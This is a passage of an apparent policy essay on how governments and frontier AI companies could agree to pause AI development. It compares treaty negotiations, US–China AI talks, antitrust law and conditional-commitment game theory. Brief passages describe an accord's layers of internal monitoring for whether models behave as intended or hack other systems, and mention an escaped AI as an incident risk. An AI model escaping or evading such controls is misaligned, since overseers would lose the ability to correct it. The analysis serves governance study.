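| Anti-personnel mines | 11 months (1996–97) | 15 months |
| All nuclear tests | 2 years 8 months (1994–96) | Not in force after 30 years |
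| Wildlife of the high seas | 4 years 6 months (2018–23) | 2 years 4 months |
| Law of the sea | 9 years (1973–82) | 12 years |
| Chemical weapons | 12 years (1980–92) | 4 years 3 months |

The table leaves out the time before formal negotiations began. Governments at the United Nations had discussed protecting marine life on the high seas for more than a decade before 2018.

### Consensus at the Conference on Disarmament

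The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the main permanent forum for negotiating arms treaties. Its 65 members decide everything by consensus, including each year's programme of work, so a single government can stop a negotiation before it starts. The conference negotiated the chemical weapons ban but has not completed a treaty since the 1990s.

The Conference on Disarmament has failed to negotiate a treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly asked for the treaty in 1993, and the conference agreed on a mandate in 1995. Talks began in August 1998 and lapsed within weeks. The members could not agree to restart them the next year, partly because China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space and the United States did not. In May 2009 all 65 members accepted a programme that included negotiations on the ban. Pakistan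 then blocked the arrangements for carrying out the programme, and the negotiations never resumed.

Pakistan objected that the ban would cover only future production. In Pakistan's view, India already had more material, and since 2008 it had been able to buy foreign uranium for its civilian reactors, which left more of its own for weapons. A ban would have made India's advantage permanent. A company that expects to overtake the leading AI developer could object to a pause for much the same reason.

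Replacing consensus with a majority vote would have let the talks begin, but it would not have bound Pakistan, and India would probably not have stopped production while Pakistan continued. Even without a treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they stopped making fissile material for weapons.

### Forty-four signatures for a test ban

In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the same conference. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the assembly adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them could block it.

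The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the Conference on Disarmament's work in 1996 and had nuclear reactors for power or research. Britain, China and Russia were among the governments that insisted on such a condition, because they didn't want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to being on the list and refused to sign.

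Almost 180 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it needs to take effect have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Several of these governments are waiting for one another. Many analysts expect China to ratify only after the United States does, and Pakistan is unlikely to move before India. Requiring all 44 assures each state that it won't be bound alone, but it also lets any one of them stop the treaty from taking effect.

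The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been useful even though it is not in force. Its members set up a preparatory organisation that has built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and this network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996. But inspectors can't visit the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force. States could also start building a monitoring system for an AI agreement before all of them had ratified it, though the agreement would probably depend more on access to data centers than a test ban depends on access to test sites.

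### The cloning ban that everyone wanted

In August 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a ban on reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as another person. Almost no government defended the practice, so the treaty should have been easy to negotiate.

The disagreement was about another use of the same technique. Scientists wanted to clone human embryos and take stem cells from them for medical research. The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries wanted the treaty to ban this too, because they thought it was wrong to create embryos in order to destroy them. They feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable. Britain, Belgium, China and others refused to give up the research.

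In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question of human cloning for two years, and the full assembly later shortened the delay to one. In March 2005 the assembly adopted a declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration is not binding, and Britain announced that it would continue its research.

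Governments spent three and a half years negotiating a ban that nearly all of them supported and ended up without one. Supporters of the wider ban could have accepted the narrow one and kept campaigning for the rest, but they would have lost their best leverage. AI negotiations could fail the same way. Governments that want to stop all training of more powerful models might refuse a ban limited to models that can help make biological weapons if they thought it would make the other training look legitimate.

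### Tightening a treaty without renegotiating it

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect once states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined. It restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Members can tighten the limits unusually quickly through a process called adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can cut the permitted amounts of a chemical or bring forward its phase-out date. The change doesn't need ratification by national legislatures, and it binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after they receive formal notice.

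Members can use this power only on chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which states have to ratify. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members adjusted the treaty to phase out the original chemicals by 2000, instead of only halving the use of the most important ones. They also amended it to add other chemicals. The adjustment bound every member by March 1991, about eight months later. The amendment took more than two years to enter into force, in August 1992, and then applied only to states that had ratified it.

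Governments had several reasons to accept being outvoted. They knew which chemicals they could be told to cut, and panels of scientists and engineers reviewed the evidence at least every four years. Under the original rules, the states in the majority had to account for at least half of the members' consumption, so small consumers could not impose cuts on large ones. Developing countries later won a rule requiring separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. A member can also leave with a year's notice after being bound by the limits for four years. In practice, members have made every adjustment by consensus, although the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for one of them to hold out.

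This design would suit a limit on the computation used to train AI models. As researchers learn to get more out of the same hardware, the members would have to lower the limit, and they could do so in months if they had agreed to adjustments in advance. The design would work less well for a dispute like the one over cloning, because adjustment can't extend a treaty to an activity that some members never agreed to restrict.

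### An alarm that orders nothing

The director-general of the World Health Organization can act much faster. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties, the director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general must consult the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision and can overrule either. In July 2022, more committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox than supported it, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway.

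A declaration allows the director-general to issue recommendations, for example on screening travellers. These expire after three months unless renewed, and states can ignore them. The director-general can't close a border, stop a flight or send investigators into a country without its consent.

Governments agreed to this in 2005, two years after China concealed the early spread of SARS. They wanted a warning that the affected country could not block. But they knew a warning could damage a country's trade and tourism, and they were unwilling to let an international official decide how they should respond.

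COVID-19 showed that this system can act quickly, but that countries may not follow it. The committee split on January 23, 2020, over whether to recommend a declaration. It recommended one a week later, and Tedros made it the same day, when fewer than 100 cases had been confirmed outside China. An independent panel later found that many countries then wasted February by waiting to see what would happen. Many also restricted travel, against the WHO's advice.

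The International Health Regulations are easier to update than most treaties because an amendment binds every party that doesn't reject it by a deadline. Amendments adopted in June 2024 took effect in September 2025 without waiting for dozens of legislatures to approve them. The United States rejected the amendments, so they don't bind it.

### Treaty time and AI time

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete alone had been doubling about every four months. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that new models also appear about every four months on average. If the doubling continued, the length of tasks would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) in *m* months:

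| Process | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period for a Montreal adjustment | 6 | About 3 times |
| Negotiating the Montreal Protocol | 9 | About 5 times |
| A two-year negotiation | 24 | 64 times |
| Negotiating the 1996 test ban | 32 | 256 times |

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow from one hour to 64 hours during two years of talks. The trend may not last that long, and task length is only one measure of ability. But negotiators could easily spend those two years agreeing on rules for models that were six generations old by the time anyone signed.

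Inspectors would have a similar problem. By Goldstein's figures, total AI computing capacity has grown more than fourfold a year since 2022. At that rate, an inspection plan drawn up at the start of two-year talks would have to cover more than 16 times as much computing power by the end.

Anthropic pointed to the inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and warned that such systems had taken decades to build. "We don't have that long," the company wrote. This warning is a little too pessimistic about the negotiations, since the United States and the Soviet Union took about six years to agree on that treaty, including more than a year when they weren't talking. Most of the decades went into developing the technology and trust that made inspections possible.

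Rivals can also stop informally while they negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, when their talks began. The arrangement had no inspectors and lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A similar pause in AI would give negotiators time, but a secret training run would be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

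### The US–China channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a first exchange on AI during trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side. Their wording is almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

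The agreement left most practical questions open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

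The next exchange was due in November. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence", as Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. But this Chinese account doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, and neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers Bessent's remarks the next day. On November 24, a commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as planned for that month. It is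 therefore unclear whether the two governments held the exchange or counted the leaders' conversation instead.

Bessent announced one result from Shenzhen, an understanding that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad.

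The September agreement is still more than the two countries had before. An incident channel could let one government tell the other that an escaped AI was not a deliberate attack. But the Caixin commentary points out that such a channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

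The United Nations has been slower, even though it hasn't attempted a treaty. In September 2024 its members agreed in principle to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. They settled the terms in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, the latter over American opposition. The panel's job is to summarise the evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk. Neither can order anyone to do anything, and both cover only non-military AI.

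On November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Negotiators finished the ozone and landmine treaties within a year, but they started with a much clearer idea of what they wanted to ban. Guterres's term also ends on December 31, so a successor will have to pursue the proposal. Trump, whose country leads in AI, openly rejected global regulation of the technology four days before Guterres's call, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

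Smaller groups can move faster if they leave out whoever disagrees. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement could help the companies that signed learn from one another's accidents, but it can't reassure any of them that their main rivals will slow down.

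### Is the real problem a lack of will?

Governments can reach agreements very quickly when they want to. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and Soviet authorities kept it from the public for two days while the fallout drifted across Europe. Six months later, a treaty requiring states to report such accidents was in force. Experts drafted it in about four weeks, and it needed only three states' consent to take effect. On one view, other negotiations take longer because governments don't want an agreement, and they complain about procedure to hide this.

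Much of this is true. The accident treaty required governments to give up very little, whereas a ban on weapons or a pause on AI could make them lose a strategic advantage. Governments also choose their own procedures, and a government that dislikes a treaty can demand entry conditions that it expects others to fail.

The same governments act at different speeds under different rules, which a lack of will can't explain. The rules determine how many unwilling governments it takes to stop the rest. The members of the Montreal Protocol wanted both of the changes they made in London, but one took effect about 17 months after the other because states had to ratify it. In 1996 the test ban failed under the consensus rule in Geneva, then passed by a majority in New York within weeks, though hardly any government had changed its mind.

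Willing governments can therefore go ahead without the others, but this only helps if success doesn't depend on the others. Talks under an existing UN weapons convention, which also worked by consensus, ended in 1996 without a ban on landmines. The countries that wanted a ban then negotiated one separately in less than a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still saved many lives because its members destroyed tens of millions of mines. A pause on frontier AI without the United States or China would achieve far less.

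Preparation also speeds up agreement. The experts who drafted the Chernobyl treaty so quickly could work from guidelines on reporting accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. Public alarm after an AI accident may last only a year or two, and governments will have a much better chance of reaching an agreement in that time if they already have a draft text and a tested way to monitor data centers.

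The US–China channel is a fairly good test of the two explanations. It doesn't need a vote by dozens of countries or Senate approval, and officials could settle who answers the phone and which incidents to report in a few meetings. Some delay is understandable, since each side has to decide how much to reveal about its own models. But if the channel still has no staff or agreed thresholds by late 2027, procedure will be a weak explanation for the delay.

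## What competition law lets companies agree

The few companies at the frontier of AI could probably agree on a pause much faster than governments can, but doing so might be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint pause would be an agreement not to develop new products for a while.

The members of a cartel, such as cement makers that have agreed to raise prices, are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can earn more by undercutting the rest. They need promises, inspections and punishments to hold one another to the agreement. Legislators wrote antitrust laws to deny them those tools, because customers are better off when a cartel breaks up. Companies that wanted to pause AI for everyone's safety would need the same tools.

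### The Sherman Act

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts don't apply these words literally. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

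The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a six-month pause had made each of 20 million AI subscriptions worth $2 a month less. The losses would be $240 million and the award $720 million, and any one of the companies that agreed to the pause might have to pay all of it.

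That is only about 1% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing in a year. Executives may worry more about years of litigation or about criminal prosecution, which can lead to prison. A judge could also order the companies to abandon the pause.

### When engineers pleaded safety

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself does harm. It therefore didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

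This is a serious problem for a joint pause, since the main argument for one is that competition makes AI companies careless. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts are unlikely to accept that argument. Courts might be more lenient if the danger were catastrophic and fell mostly on people who had never bought the product.

The companies could instead argue that a pause improves competition, for example by giving customers safer models to choose from. A similar argument had some success in 1993, when a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider whether an agreement among elite universities on financial aid had widened students' choices. But in a 2021 case about college sports, the Supreme Court repeated that people who want an exception for a social goal should ask Congress.

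### Three designs for a pause

Felstead examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit to pausing.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, because section 1 applies only to agreements. A company may even pause because a rival has, as long as the two have no understanding. Anthropic's six-week delay was legally safe for this reason, but nothing obliges rivals to follow a company that pauses alone.

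In another version, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any company's model has failed its test. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failure would still halt its rivals' work. Separate contracts may not help much. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to withhold popular toys from discount warehouse clubs. Each wanted to know that its competitors were doing the same, and a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. The AI companies could reduce the legal risk by letting the auditor stop only the company whose model failed, but then its rivals would continue their work.

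A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and condemn it outright. The companies' best reply might be that judges have too little experience with such agreements to presume them illegal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts have sometimes accepted this as a reason to use the rule of reason. Even then, the companies would have to explain why the *Professional Engineers* decision didn't defeat their safety argument.

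These designs lead to what Felstead calls the "real quagmire". A company will stop only if it can rely on the others, so it wants a clear commitment, notice when a test fails, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. But each of these also helps a plaintiff prove an agreement and its terms. If the companies leave them out to reduce the legal risk, they have less reason to trust one another. Anthropic has publicly offered to pause if others verifiably did so, and even that offer could become evidence of an agreement if its rivals accepted.

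The companies also couldn't count on a court to enforce the pause. Judges generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company that secretly resumed training could defend itself by arguing that its promise was illegal.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

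The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered two days later that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

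The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. The executives never named a speed or a date, and companies can share an opinion without conspiring. The private work that Lehane mentioned might matter more, depending on whether it covered testing methods or release dates. There seems to have been no ruling by early December. Even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from publicly asking for permission.

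Amodei and Altman may both be right about the waiver, because companies can do a good deal of joint safety work without one. Felstead thinks testing one another's models and sharing accident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the dispute suggests. An agreement on how fast to develop AI carries much more antitrust risk.

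### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely describes an agreement to pause a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would differ from that agreement because it would hold back a technology that might endanger people, rather than one that protected them. Companies can defend an agreement under EU law by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, shares the benefits with consumers, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A pause that included every frontier developer would have particular trouble meeting the last condition.

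### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should set up:

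1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

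The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though its text mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Neither Basu nor Mascellino reports any provision for stopping or slowing development. A board committee that learned of a serious problem could halt its own company's training, but the other five companies could carry on.

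The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This makes it awkward for the Trump administration to sue them merely for meeting, but others still could. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had quietly approved of it. If the AI companies used their meetings to agree on a pause, Trump's signature on the accord would be a weak defence.

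### Ways to make a joint pause lawful

The government could protect a joint pause in several ways. The times below are rough estimates, and an administration that was frightened enough could probably move faster.

| Remedy | Who must act | Likely time | Main safeguard against collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Months | The agencies can still sue |
| Advance clearance | Justice Department or FTC, when companies ask | A week to several months | Officials examine the plan first |
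| Defense Production Act agreement | The president and the attorney general | About three months | Officials supervise the meetings |
| Narrow exemption | Congress | Months at best, possibly years | Strict terms and an expiry date |
| Law ordering a stop | Congress | Months at best, possibly years | Legislators set the terms |

The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work. Felstead explains that the old guidelines offered a "safety zone" to companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, or to joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. A pause that covered the whole frontier would fail both tests, so reviving those guidelines would not be enough to protect it. The agencies could say in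 new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but the guidelines wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so they couldn't have prevented the subscribers' suit.

Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue over a plan, or request an advisory opinion from the FTC. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Justice Department then allowed six drug companies to share information about manufacturing capacity for antibody treatments. But those companies wanted to produce more medicine, which is much easier to approve than an agreement to produce less. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention not to sue, and private plaintiffs still can. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer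 would leave them more exposed than before.

Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance or prompt clearance letters. One doubted that, after *Professional Engineers*, even the agencies could lawfully accept less competition in return for safety. Guidance and clearance therefore seem better suited to shared testing than to a pause.

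Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for the national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a legal defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, unless they use the agreement to break antitrust law on purpose. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Officials chair the meetings and keep a full record, and agreements expire after five years unless the government renews them.

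In May 2020 the government began drafting an agreement of this kind to coordinate supplies of masks, medicines and other pandemic equipment, and it took effect that August. Nobody knows whether a court would accept an agreement to stop producing something. The law's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the president could cite the danger of AI systems attacking computer networks. Such an agreement offers the strongest protection available without new legislation, but it requires a president who wants a pause.

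Congress protects some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge such research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face only single rather than triple damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it probably doesn't cover a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, provided that the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. A 2025 draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt companies that share information or help one another to reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill would clearly let a company warn its rivals about a dangerous capability, but it's less clear whether they could agree to stop developing that capability.

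Congress has passed a narrow antitrust exemption for a social goal before. In 1990 it gave television companies three years to agree on voluntary guidelines about violence on screen, but didn't allow them to organise boycotts. The three main networks announced joint standards in 1992. An AI exemption could similarly allow a pause with a fixed end date and forbid any discussion of prices or customers.

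Such limits are worth insisting on because companies can use safety rules to keep out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to pack a meeting of a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, a cheaper competitor. They said plastic was a fire hazard, and the Supreme Court later refused to shield them from antitrust liability. AI companies could abuse a pause in a similar way if they kept selling their existing models while newcomers were forbidden to train any. A pause that applied only above the current frontier would let smaller companies catch up, making it much less attractive as a cartel.

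An antitrust exemption for AI companies faced political opposition in the autumn of 2026. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought regulation and an exemption together. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

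If Congress required developers to stop at a specified level of danger, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, so there would be no conspiracy. The Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in 1943, when it upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to support their price, although growers who had arranged this privately would have formed an illegal cartel.

Companies could still lobby for rules that hurt smaller rivals, but they would have to persuade legislators in public. Felstead considers a mandatory stop the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It would also bind only companies subject to American law.

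Rivals can generally lobby together for legislation without violating antitrust law, even if the legislation would reduce competition. So AI companies that want a joint pause can already campaign together for a law requiring one, as long as they don't privately agree to stop in the meantime.

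## Promises that bind only when others are bound too

Even if the law allowed five AI developers to agree on a pause, each would hesitate to stop first because the other four might carry on. A conditional commitment avoids this problem by binding each developer only when named others have made the same promise. A developer can keep working as before until the others sign, so it gives up almost nothing by signing early.

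A conditional promise to pause has to depend on what the others have signed, because they can all sign before anyone stops. If five developers each say "we will stop once the other four have stopped", nobody ever stops, and all five have kept their word. If each instead signs a document saying "we will stop on March 1 if all five of us have signed by February 1", the last signature commits all five to stopping on the same day.

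The agreement may not need every developer. Its participation threshold is the number or share of parties that must join before it binds anyone.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose each of the five developers loses 10 by stopping, and each stop gives each of the five a benefit of 4, for example by lowering the risk of an accident.

| Developers that stop | Each one that stops gets | Each one that continues gets |
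|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | – |

A developer that stops loses 10 and gains only 4 from its own stop, so it is always 6 worse off than if it had continued. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Without an agreement, all five continue and get 0, although each would get 10 if they all stopped.

With a threshold of five, signing is safe. If the other four have signed, signing raises a developer's payoff from 0 to 10. If any of them hasn't, the agreement binds nobody, so signing has no effect. But any one developer can block the pause. Even if each is independently 90% likely to sign, the chance that all five do is only 59%. A developer might refuse in order to be paid to sign, since the other four stand to gain 40 between them. Or it might refuse because a joint pause would actually hurt it. If stopping set it back 25 instead of 10,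 it would end up 5 worse off, and the others would have to compensate it.

A threshold of three is harder to block, but it lets two developers free-ride, getting 12 each while the three that stop get 2 each. If exactly two others have signed, a developer wants to sign because it then gets 2 instead of 0. If three others have signed, it prefers to stay out and get 12 instead of 6. So each developer has a reason to wait for three others to sign. If the five decide separately and each is equally likely to sign, signing and staying out have equal expected payoffs when that probability is about 31%. At that probability, three or more sign only about 18% of the time.

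A threshold also does not deter cheating after the pause begins. When all five have stopped, a developer that secretly resumes gets 16 instead of 10, and the four that keep their word get 6. The threshold removes the fear of stopping alone, but the temptation to cheat lasts as long as the pause does, so the parties also need a way to detect cheating.

### Paying people to sign

Economists call this kind of promise an assurance contract when people use it to pay for something they will all share. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works similarly, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding goal by a deadline.

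Assurance contracts can fail even when everyone wants them to succeed. A developer that expects two others not to sign will think its own signature makes no difference, so it may not bother. If every developer thinks this way, nobody signs.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signed if the threshold is missed. Suppose the payment is 1 and all five developers must sign. A developer that signs gets 10 if the others all sign and 1 if they don't, while one that refuses gets 0. Signing is better whatever the others do, so all five sign and the sponsor pays nothing. The payment is less effective with a threshold of three, because a developer still gains more by refusing if enough others sign. It raises the chance that three or more sign from 18% to about 34%.

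A government or a foundation could sponsor such a contract for AI developers. With a threshold of five, the bonus needs to cover only the costs of signing, such as lawyers' fees and nervous investors. These are far smaller than the cost of a pause.

However, a bonus can attract signers who don't want the agreement to succeed. A developer that would lose 5 from a joint pause should sign for a bonus of 1 if it thinks the chance of failure is above five in six. Even without a bonus, a company that is sure one of its rivals will refuse can sign just for the publicity. The first few signatures are therefore weak evidence of who is willing to stop. A company that adds the last missing signature is much more believable, because it knows it will have to stop.

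### What people do in experiments

Many people will cooperate if others do. In an experiment published in 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, the same ratio as in the example above. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The experimenters then applied one randomly chosen member's table in each group, so the answers affected real payments.

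Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, although they would have earned most by giving nothing. Another 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others did. Even the first group tended to give somewhat less than the others' average, so cooperation that relies on people matching one another is likely to shrink over time.

Robyn Dawes and colleagues tested in 1986 whether people hold back because they fear wasting their contribution or because they hope to ride free. They put strangers into groups of seven and gave each $5 to keep or contribute. If enough of the group contributed (three people in some groups and five in others), all seven received $10, whether or not they had contributed. There were three versions:

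- In the ordinary version, contributors lost their $5 if too few others joined them.
- With a money-back guarantee, contributors got their $5 back if the group fell short. This removed the fear of wasting it.
- With enforced contributions, people who had kept their $5 had to hand it over if the group succeeded. This removed the gain from riding free.

Between half and two-thirds of people contributed in the ordinary version of the experiment. The money-back guarantee raised this only slightly, while enforced contributions raised it to about 90%. A participation threshold for a pause is a money-back guarantee, so it may also raise participation only slightly. It does much more if it requires everyone to join, because nobody is left outside to free-ride.

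People may also refuse an agreement that benefits them if it benefits free riders more. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) let groups of four set up an institution that forced its members to contribute. Most of the institutions they formed included all four people, and would-be members often rejected smaller ones that would have left them better off. Similarly, three developers might turn down a gain of 2 each because their two rivals would each gain 12.

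Tabarrok's bonus has also done well in laboratory experiments. In 2021 Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas reported that paying contributors when a campaign failed could raise the rate of successful campaigns by half or more. Paying the bonus only to those who signed up early worked about as well and cost less.

These experiments used small sums, and the experimenters enforced every promise automatically, so the results are better evidence about which incentives matter than about how often AI companies would sign such a promise.

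### Ozone: a threshold and a trade ban

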